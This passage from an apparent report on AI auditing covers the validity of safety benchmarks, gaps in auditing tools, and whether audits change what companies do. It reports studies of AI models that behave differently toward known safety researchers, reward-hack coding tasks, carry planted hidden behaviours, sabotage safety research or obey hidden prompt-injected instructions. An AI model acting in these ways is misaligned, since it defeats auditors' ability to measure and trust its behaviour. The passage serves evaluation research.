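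Safety tests whose scores rose with general capability mostly measured what a model knows. Scores on tests of how a model behaves were less closely related to capability or fell as it increased. This makes sense because a more capable model is better at identifying the expected answer to a moral question, whether or not it would act on that answer. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring how each test's scores relate to capability.

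The strong negative result for WMDP should also be read with care. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that know less, so it is close to a reversed capability test. A company can't improve its score by building a more capable model, which makes the test hard to use for safetywashing. But an auditor who knew how capable a model was could have roughly predicted its score. The test is most informative when a company has tried to remove the dangerous knowledge, as Moonshot did with hacking, because the model should then know less about weapons than its general ability would suggest.

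Even the choice of formula can determine whether a test follows capability. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). For a model that always states confidence *c* and is right a share *p* of the time,

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

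A lower Brier score is better, but only its first term concerns calibration. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always assigns 80% confidence to its answers, while model B is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. B is perfectly calibrated, yet A gets the better score, 0.10 against 0.24, because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, results on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that used only the calibration term.

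### Tests of the same concept that disagree

Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this too, and also compared safety tests with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They then set aside eight whose rankings they couldn't rely on. One of these had instructions to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

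Among the remaining 48, capability tests of the same concept agreed with each other more than safety tests of the same concept did, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of recognising unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests in their own group, so a model could do well on one bias test and badly on another.

Capability tests had the opposite problem. Rankings on reasoning tests resembled rankings on knowledge tests as much as they resembled each other, so the two labels made little difference. This may not matter much to a customer, who can get a rough idea of general ability from either kind of test, but an auditor who picks the wrong bias test may clear a biased model.

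The clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark in their study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also has a bias score, which developers report less often than accuracy.

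Greater ability can also make a model look worse. In another fairness test, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and sex, and scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may make more unequal predictions. Scores on this test were more closely related to knowledge than to other measures of bias, and models with more knowledge tended to score lower.

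How researchers scored answers also mattered, often more than the subject of the test. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade free-form answers tended to produce similar rankings, even when they tested different subjects. Results for race and sex on the same bias benchmark agreed far more closely than results for race on two different benchmarks. An auditor who wants a second opinion should therefore choose a test with a different format.

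These findings seem to hold for newer models too. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The difference in agreement between capability and safety tests was larger among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38, against 0.21 for earlier models).

Disagreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are bad, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score that adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Those signs don't have to rise and fall together for each to be worth checking. Bias may also have several parts that vary separately, in which case passing one bias test shows only that a model lacks one kind of bias.

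### Useless answers that score well

A model can sometimes score well on a safety test without any judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including one called R-Judge. The model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

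F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2π ÷ (1 + π), which is 0.690 in R-Judge, where π is 0.527.

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, barely more than the program. An easy fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, which gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

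An average of several safety tests can have a similar fault. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Models that scored well on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound harmful (a correlation of about −0.7). Suppose an auditor averages three tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on three tests and 0% on the fourth, an average of 75%. A more useful model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones averages only about 74%.

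Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also estimated how many separate qualities the eight benchmarks measure. One quality explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers say the names are interpretations, and one of the two tests behind "truthfulness" was designed to measure refusal. Still, the result shows that a single safety score hides important differences.

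### Rankings based on a few models

Wang and colleagues found that a model's apparent safety depended heavily on the test. Besides R-Judge, they used InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm, which checks whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. These are four of the 18 models they ran on all three, with scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

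| Model | R-Judge, safe records cleared | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was the worst at recognizing safe records as safe. Its AgentHarm score may overstate its safety, because the benchmark counts an attempt at a harmful task as safe if the model fails through incompetence.

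When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off, as models that correctly judged more of R-Judge's safe records to be safe did worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The result for all 18 was also unstable, and leaving out a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

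Claims that a safety test follows general ability can also depend on how many models are tested and how their answers are scored. Across nine models, the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16, but scoring the same answers by F1 raised it to 0.76.

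*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar lack of agreement among four agent-safety tests on 12 models. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25.

These tests may disagree because obeying a hidden instruction and helping a malicious user are different failures, and a developer may have prevented only one. Tests of the same narrow failure can agree well. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, although the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and another test of refusing harmful requests. An auditor can therefore measure with some confidence how well a model refuses harmful requests,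 but shouldn't describe the result as a measure of the model's overall safety.

### From a test score to real harm

Two tests may give similar results and still be poor measures of how much harm a model does. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. Benchmark designers turn a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number, and each step may lose something important. Of the 210 benchmarks, 68% used single exchanges, although people often reveal what they want over a long conversation. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 79%, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed.

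A pass rate doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. In one set of tests that Yu and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 91,000 requests of all kinds, and one unrefused request for sexual content in every 111. These frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The more frequent failure isn't necessarily the worse problem, since one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

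Potential harm also depends on how many people use a product. Yu and colleagues tested newer models on conversations in which American teenagers discuss their mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The exact multiple is unreliable because it rests on rough assumptions about how many teenagers use each product and how often. But an auditor who reported only the failure rates would have called the products equally dangerous.

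### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that it is impossible to build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. To score one, someone would have to know which answers are right, and they give several reasons why nobody does.

Some researchers have used moral dilemmas as test questions. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out conflicts between moral theories and intuitions. The cases deliberately have no agreed answer, so marking a model's responses right or wrong misuses them.

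Researchers could ask the public for the answers instead. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. LaCroix and Luccioni object that what people say they would choose doesn't establish what a car ought to do. A company may also have a commercial reason to prefer a different answer. Customers might refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, even if that were right.

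The more general objection is that a benchmark presupposes moral facts that people can know. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Some think a statement such as "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and can't be true or false. Others think all such statements are false, because there are no objective moral values for them to describe. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but argue that AI researchers can't simply assume the answer.

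Finally, they argue that a benchmark would fail even if everyone agreed on the moral facts, because no set of questions can cover the endless variety of rare situations in the world. These gaps are more dangerous for a self-driving car than for a chess program, since a mistake in an unfamiliar situation could kill someone rather than just lose a game.

This is a strong argument against giving a model a single score for ethics, but a much weaker one against testing for particular wrongs. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that moral theories often recommend the same action, and an auditor can check whether a hiring tool marks people down for their race without resolving moral dilemmas. Measurement also needs only an agreed standard, not an objective moral truth. A driving examiner doesn't need a theory of ethics to fail someone who ignores a red light. LaCroix and Luccioni could reply that the examiner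 is measuring obedience to the rules, not ethics. That is true, but an audit always compares a system with a stated standard, so an auditor can accept the point and still do the audit.

The argument about rare situations shows that passing a test can't prove a system will always behave well, but a failed test is still useful. If the argument made testing pointless, there would also be no point in testing aircraft or medicines, because it applies equally to them.

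LaCroix and Luccioni propose talking about values instead of ethics, and saying what the values are and whose they are. Yu and colleagues similarly want designers of safety benchmarks to say whether experts, policies or affected communities decided what counts as harm, and to revise the tests with those communities. If demographic groups rate the same answer differently, Yu and colleagues want designers to treat the disagreement as information rather than average it away as error. This makes a test more transparent, but someone still has to choose whose values to use. Teams that use ethics-based methods such as Z-Inspection discuss that choice openly and don't try to reduce it to a score.

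Even if everyone agreed on the right answers, a test of moral knowledge such as ETHICS wouldn't show what a model does when a user or an employer wants something else.

### When abler models really are safer

Safety test scores may also correlate with capability because capability makes a model safer. A chatbot that knows more about medicine should give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses. Scores on any good test of that danger would correlate with medical knowledge, and that would be a poor reason to reject the test.

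*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. But the more capable models still acted on unchecked assumptions and gave in to malicious users. The result excludes attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so it doesn't measure how often such failures cause harm.

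In other tests, more capable models were little or no safer. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a study of how readily models choose unsafe actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most likely to act unsafely. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well newer models apply human rights to people's actual lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable model in the test, was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

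*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared 12 models that ran simulated businesses and emailed each other. The models that made the most money on their own were no more or less likely than the others to send misaligned messages. However, a study of only 12 models would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 more often than not.

General ability seems to help when the harm comes from ignorance or confusion. It helps much less when the harm depends on what a model is willing to do, and it makes misuse more dangerous. Ren and colleagues therefore accept that more capable models may score better on a sound safety test, but they do not conclude that the total risk will fall. They suggest that safety researchers focus on problems that won't go away as models improve.

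That is sensible advice for researchers, but an auditor can't always follow it, because a correlation measures how similarly two tests rank models, not how safe any model is. Suppose ten medical chatbots rank in the same order for general ability and for avoiding dosing errors, so that ρ is 1. The best of them might still get one dose in 200 wrong. A hospital needs to know that error rate and can't get it from any capability score.

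An auditor checking a company's claim of progress on safety can compare its new model with other companies' models of about the same ability. Suppose the new model scores 88% on a safety test, up from 80% for the old one, and the other companies' models average 87%. Most of the eight-point gain probably came from making the model more capable, and the company's safety work may have added only about one point. The comparison is worth making because developers differ. Among models with similar knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. Each developer had only a few models in the study, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that a company's own choices substantially affect safety.

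## What tools and research auditors lack

Besides a valid test, an audit needs someone to discover that a system is in use and whom it might hurt, get data about it, and report the results to people who can act on them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, examined how well existing tools support this work. They catalogued 390 tools, counting documents such as checklists as well as software, and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditors. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

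| Stage of an audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and systems to audit | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's fairness checklist |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube project |
| Analysing performance | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets |
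| Advocacy | 13 | A hub for people fighting benefit cuts made by algorithms |

These counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table has slightly higher counts for most stages, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance. The counts from the text add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

Standards and performance analysis account for almost three-quarters of all the tools. "Performance" here means any measurement of how a system behaves, so this stage includes 27 tools for fairness as well as 63 for accuracy or safety. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle and 41 are checklists or other forms of self-assessment. Only 8% of the standards tools include any code or data.

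A small number of tools doesn't always mean a serious shortage. Having only two specialised tools for communication may matter less than having only 12 for access, because an auditor can write up results in a word processor but can't replace the access tools alone. Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English and for publicly listed tools, so they will have missed some that companies keep private.

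### What auditors complained about

Lack of access to data was among auditors' most frequent complaints. One auditor at a civil society group said that companies usually let in only "the people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. Platforms may ask auditors to explain their purpose in advance, which gives the platforms a chance to prepare. Reddit and Twitter had also begun charging for data that researchers relied on.

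Auditors can instead write programs that collect data from a website, but these break often and may violate the site's terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. Several interviewees worried about prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One journalist still preferred to work from outside, arguing that inside access can be "a trap" because the company controls what the auditor sees, and that the outputs are what affect people's lives.

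That approach works best for systems the public can use. *Access Denied* (2025) points out that most proposed data collection methods suit online platforms and other user-facing systems. An outsider can ask a chatbot thousands of questions but can't send applications through an employer's private hiring software.

Interviewees also found checklists too vague to follow or too narrowly concerned with fairness. One wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit", and another had to combine separate tools to cover privacy, transparency and whether a system can explain its decisions. Ojewale and colleagues found few tools for checking whether a product works at all. The auditors' complaint therefore supports both auditing a wider range of harms and outside scrutiny of basic performance.

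### Tools and surveys since 2023

Ojewale and colleagues last added tools to their catalogue in September 2023. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites a later total of 435 tools, but the emphasis hasn't changed much. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper that draws on the catalogue, still finds too little support for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy. It adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language and don't account for the setting in which people use a system.

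The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added two tools to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in early November 2026. TrustEval generates new test questions for every run, which should make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering answers. The other tool is a checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data. Both belong to stages that already had plenty of tools, although two entries can't establish a trend. The OECD doesn't vet the tools it lists.

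The biggest change is that AI now does some of the auditing, as with Petri and Bloom. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) asked 71 people to find failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the agents' judgements and drafts with little change, so an agent's mistake could easily end up in the final report.

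### Harms without an accepted measure

Auditors have hardly any tools for assessing some harms because nobody has agreed how to measure them. The clearest example is the working conditions of people who label data, on which Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results. Pay is simple to measure if the company discloses it. The effects of looking at violent or abusive material all day are much harder to measure, and Park and colleagues note that such exposure can also burden auditors.

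Auditors lack an accepted measure of data labellers' working conditions, so a company can choose the auditor whose method suits it. Suppose a contractor pays its labellers 50% more than the local living wage and has them watch violent videos for six hours a day. An auditor who measures pay will pass the contractor, while one who measures exposure to violence may fail it.

To develop a measure of data labellers' working conditions, researchers could work with labellers to list candidate measures, such as pay relative to living costs, hours of exposure and freedom to refuse a task. They would then record these at several contractors and follow the workers for a year or two to see which measures predict illness or resignation. Two teams should assess each contractor separately to check that the results don't depend on who applies the measures.

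Bias has the opposite problem, with many measures and little agreement among them. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models, and eight of the tests detected gender bias. But when the researchers used those eight to rank the nine models that had completed all of them, the rankings agreed less than random rankings would on average (Kendall's *W* was 0.07, compared with 0.12). The tests also disagreed about the direction of the bias. When models had to choose between equally good job candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing tended to follow traditional stereotypes.

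The models may have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models and used the six tests they had run on both groups. Several tests then gave more consistent results from one set of questions to another, but the tests still disagreed with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. With so few models, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. An auditor can reasonably use one of these tests to report that a model shows a particular kind of bias, but shouldn't use it to certify that one model is less biased than another. A useful next study would compare each test's results with the decisions models make in real hiring, to see which tests predict discrimination there.

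### Missed faults and false alarms

People who build auditing tools often don't check whether the tools work. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools for developing and governing AI responsibly. The creators of only 36.3% of the tools reported checking usability or effectiveness, and the reviewers counted even a hypothetical case study as a check. Most of the tools were for designers and developers, and few were for the people a system affects.

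Even a widely used statistical test can miss discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) studied a test of whether an insurer uses another factor as a stand-in for race. The auditor estimates how much the factor adds to the premium, first ignoring race and then taking it into account. If the estimate changes, the factor was partly standing in for race.

Suppose a poor credit record adds $100 to the premium in the first calculation (*a*) and $94 in the second (*b*), and each estimate has a standard error of $10. To judge whether the $6 change could be due to chance, the auditor needs its variance:

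Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 × Cov(*a*, *b*).

Both calculations use the same premiums, so the two estimates rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.98, the standard error of the change is only $2, and the $6 change is three times that. The usual method treats the estimates as independent and leaves out the last term, which gives a standard error of about $14 and makes the change look like noise.

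Huang and Hooker applied both methods to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual method flagged none of them. The corrected one found a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 the change also exceeded the researchers' threshold. An auditor following normal practice could therefore have cleared every company because of a mistake in the formula. The results don't prove that any particular insurer discriminates, because the data described postcode areas instead of individual customers.

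The two researchers also want audits to have three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. A company then couldn't pass merely because a small sample didn't reveal a problem. For example, if the law allowed a gap of $20 a year and the data were consistent with any gap from $5 to $40, the auditor would have to ask for more data.

Tools that investigate language models miss many faults too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in language models and tested whether an AI investigator could identify them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, with averages across tools of 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

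These figures don't count false alarms. The investigator ended each run with ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the other nine were false accusations. One tool, which altered the models' activations to make them more honest, often led them to falsely confess to misbehaviour, so the investigator followed false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%. When sabotage is rare, human auditors, like AI judges, would mostly raise false alarms, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026).

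Results from automated auditors also depend on how people set them up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material before it tested coding agents for reward hacking. When the auditor could read records of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark, one agent's average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of this increase. When the auditor had real software on which to model its scenario, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and agent. The extra material had no consistent effect on two other kinds of misbehaviour. Nobody knows which of these scores best reflects how often the agents would cheat in real work, so a company could honestly report either a low score or a high one.

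Auditors need a blind trial like those used to evaluate medical tests. Researchers would give several teams a mix of faulty and sound systems without saying which were which, then report how many faults each team found and how many sound systems it wrongly flagged. Some of the faults should have arisen by accident, so companies would have to supply old versions of models whose problems they discovered later.

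Such a trial would need many systems that are sound. Even if a tool raises no false alarms on *n* of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That bound is about 14% for 20 systems, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Testing that many would be expensive with human auditors but feasible with automated ones.

### The shortage of standards and auditors

A tool that does well in trials still has to be used in a sound audit. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). In a survey of 152 practitioners cited by Ojewale and colleagues, only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of systems that combine AI with other components and found that they generally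 lacked independent auditors and a standard to follow, which made them closer to evaluations than to audits. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete set training.

A standard can also do harm if it lets companies pass without fixing anything. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on software for analysing DNA evidence, warns that following an audit standard doesn't ensure accountability. It recommends requirements that an auditor can verify. "The company monitors its models adequately" is too vague, but an auditor can check whether "staff review every serious alert within 24 hours". Even then, staff could meet the deadline by barely reading the alerts.

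Manheim and colleagues worry that separate groups are producing inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to keep revising them, similar to bodies in accounting and aviation. Such a board would suit a field where a test can become obsolete in months, but it would still need evidence about which methods work.

Auditing would also need people to apply its tools. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds a lack of certificates and educational programmes for auditors. Auditors would also need money for computing to repeat a company's tests themselves, which Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to do.

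Researchers could test a proposed standard by having several teams audit the same company separately, some with the standard and some without. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats it as an open question whether its own requirements would lead different auditors to consistent conclusions. The researchers would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two teams each approve 90% of a company's claims at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

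κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Teams that agreed on 91% of claims would therefore have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The teams could also all agree on a wrong answer, so researchers should include some claims they know to be false. They could use the same exercise to learn which kinds of training make newcomers better at spotting false claims, which could help with the shortage of auditors.

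### Models that respond to who is asking

Well-trained auditors may still get misleading results if a model treats them differently from other people. The study *user awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) tested whether this happens by giving Claude models the same tasks from 280 apparent users. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and the others were celebrities, ordinary Americans and invented employees of AI organisations. The coding tool Claude Code can show the model a user's email address, so a model may have information about a user's identity in normal use.

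The differences were small on average. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures got slightly more cautious answers:

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had just said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Confidence that it could solve a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade it gave to another answer | −0.11 out of 10 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in its own actions | +4.0 percentage points |

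The effects were larger for some safety researchers, and for one the first measure fell by 5.0 points. Zhong and colleagues then compared that researcher with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Twenty-two models reported lower confidence to the researcher, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

Changes of one or two points would rarely alter an audit's conclusion, and Claude's average refusal rate on borderline requests was about the same for AI figures as for other people. The tasks also relied partly on models' self-descriptions, which may not match their behaviour. More worryingly, the user's identity almost never appeared in the reasoning of the newest Claude and GPT models, so an auditor who read that reasoning would probably not notice the effect. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing from a variety of ordinary-looking accounts, though a model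 may still recognise a test from its content.

Chiodo thinks auditors should go further and sample what a model does "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Research by AISI gives this view some support. AISI tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, and found that the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. Auditors who write all the questions themselves may therefore misjudge how a model answers the public.

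Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identity, doubts that having people review random samples of conversations is the solution. He told Krywko that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Random samples also tend to miss rare failures.

Both have a point, because they want to learn different things. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a common failure occurs, but only a test can show how a model might respond to something no user has tried yet. Nobody knows how well the tests predict real use. To find out, auditors could use the tests before release to predict how often a model will fail in particular ways, then compare the predictions with a large sample of real conversations, with users' personal details removed. They could also run the tests under several identities to see whether hiding who they are makes the predictions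 more accurate.

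## Whether audits change what companies do

Even an accurate audit reduces harm only if someone acts on it. The case for aiming audits at harm assumes that companies will fix what auditors find, or that customers, courts or regulators will make them. Few researchers have tested this assumption. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and campaign groups. They found that it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to a result such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule.

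### Naming companies with biased products

One of the best-documented successes is Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis software. They sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, giving the companies some weeks to respond before the published study named them the following February. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested software from two companies that were not in the first study, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

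| | In the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

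The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so those products may have improved too. Both companies could also read the published study, and Kairos responded to it publicly.

Testing the products again mattered because companies don't always describe their own fixes accurately. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. That was about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

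The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 NIST studied a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the product, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. NIST had tested such software for years before it measured these differences. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) links the change to Buolamwini and Gebru's study, so an audit can affect what other testers measure as well as what companies sell.

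To make its software fairer, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users hadn't agreed to this. An auditor who only repeated the first test would have recorded IBM's progress and missed the loss of privacy.

The companies had unusually good reasons to fix the problem. Journalists could explain it in a sentence, and each company could see that its rivals were under the same pressure. Fixing it also cut their products' overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A company that would lose sales by fixing a fault might respond differently. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face-recognition software to the police, at least for a time. Campaigners had cited the study for two years, but the companies took these steps only during nationwide protests against racism.

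### Responses to findings about frontier models

For frontier models, the largest study of what happens after an evaluation is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and narrowed down the findings in stages:

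| | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Bad results about a particular model or developer that might be a safety hazard by developers' own published standards | 211 |
| Those that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with no specific and proportionate company response on public record | 154 (86.0%) |

The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding government action.

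The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on without announcing the fix or crediting the evaluator. To count as responding, a company had to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and attribute it to the finding. Suppose companies fixed 60% of the problems, announced half of those fixes and credited the outside evaluator in half of the announcements. Only 15% of the findings would have a recorded response, about the same as the 14% in the study. The result would also be 14% if companies fixed only 14% of the problems but publicly credited the evaluator every time.

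Companies can have good reasons to stay silent about an audit. An evaluator may report a weakness privately, and the company may fix it before the evaluator publishes anything. Publishing the details could also help criminals or give plaintiffs evidence. But a public response doesn't prove the company solved the problem, as IBM's figures for its own software show.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted, but much weaker evidence that the company failed to act. Outsiders would learn more by repeating the original tests, as Raji and Buolamwini did. Anyone could do this for many findings about chatbots while the model remained available, but the auditor would need access to the company again to recheck findings about its internal monitoring.

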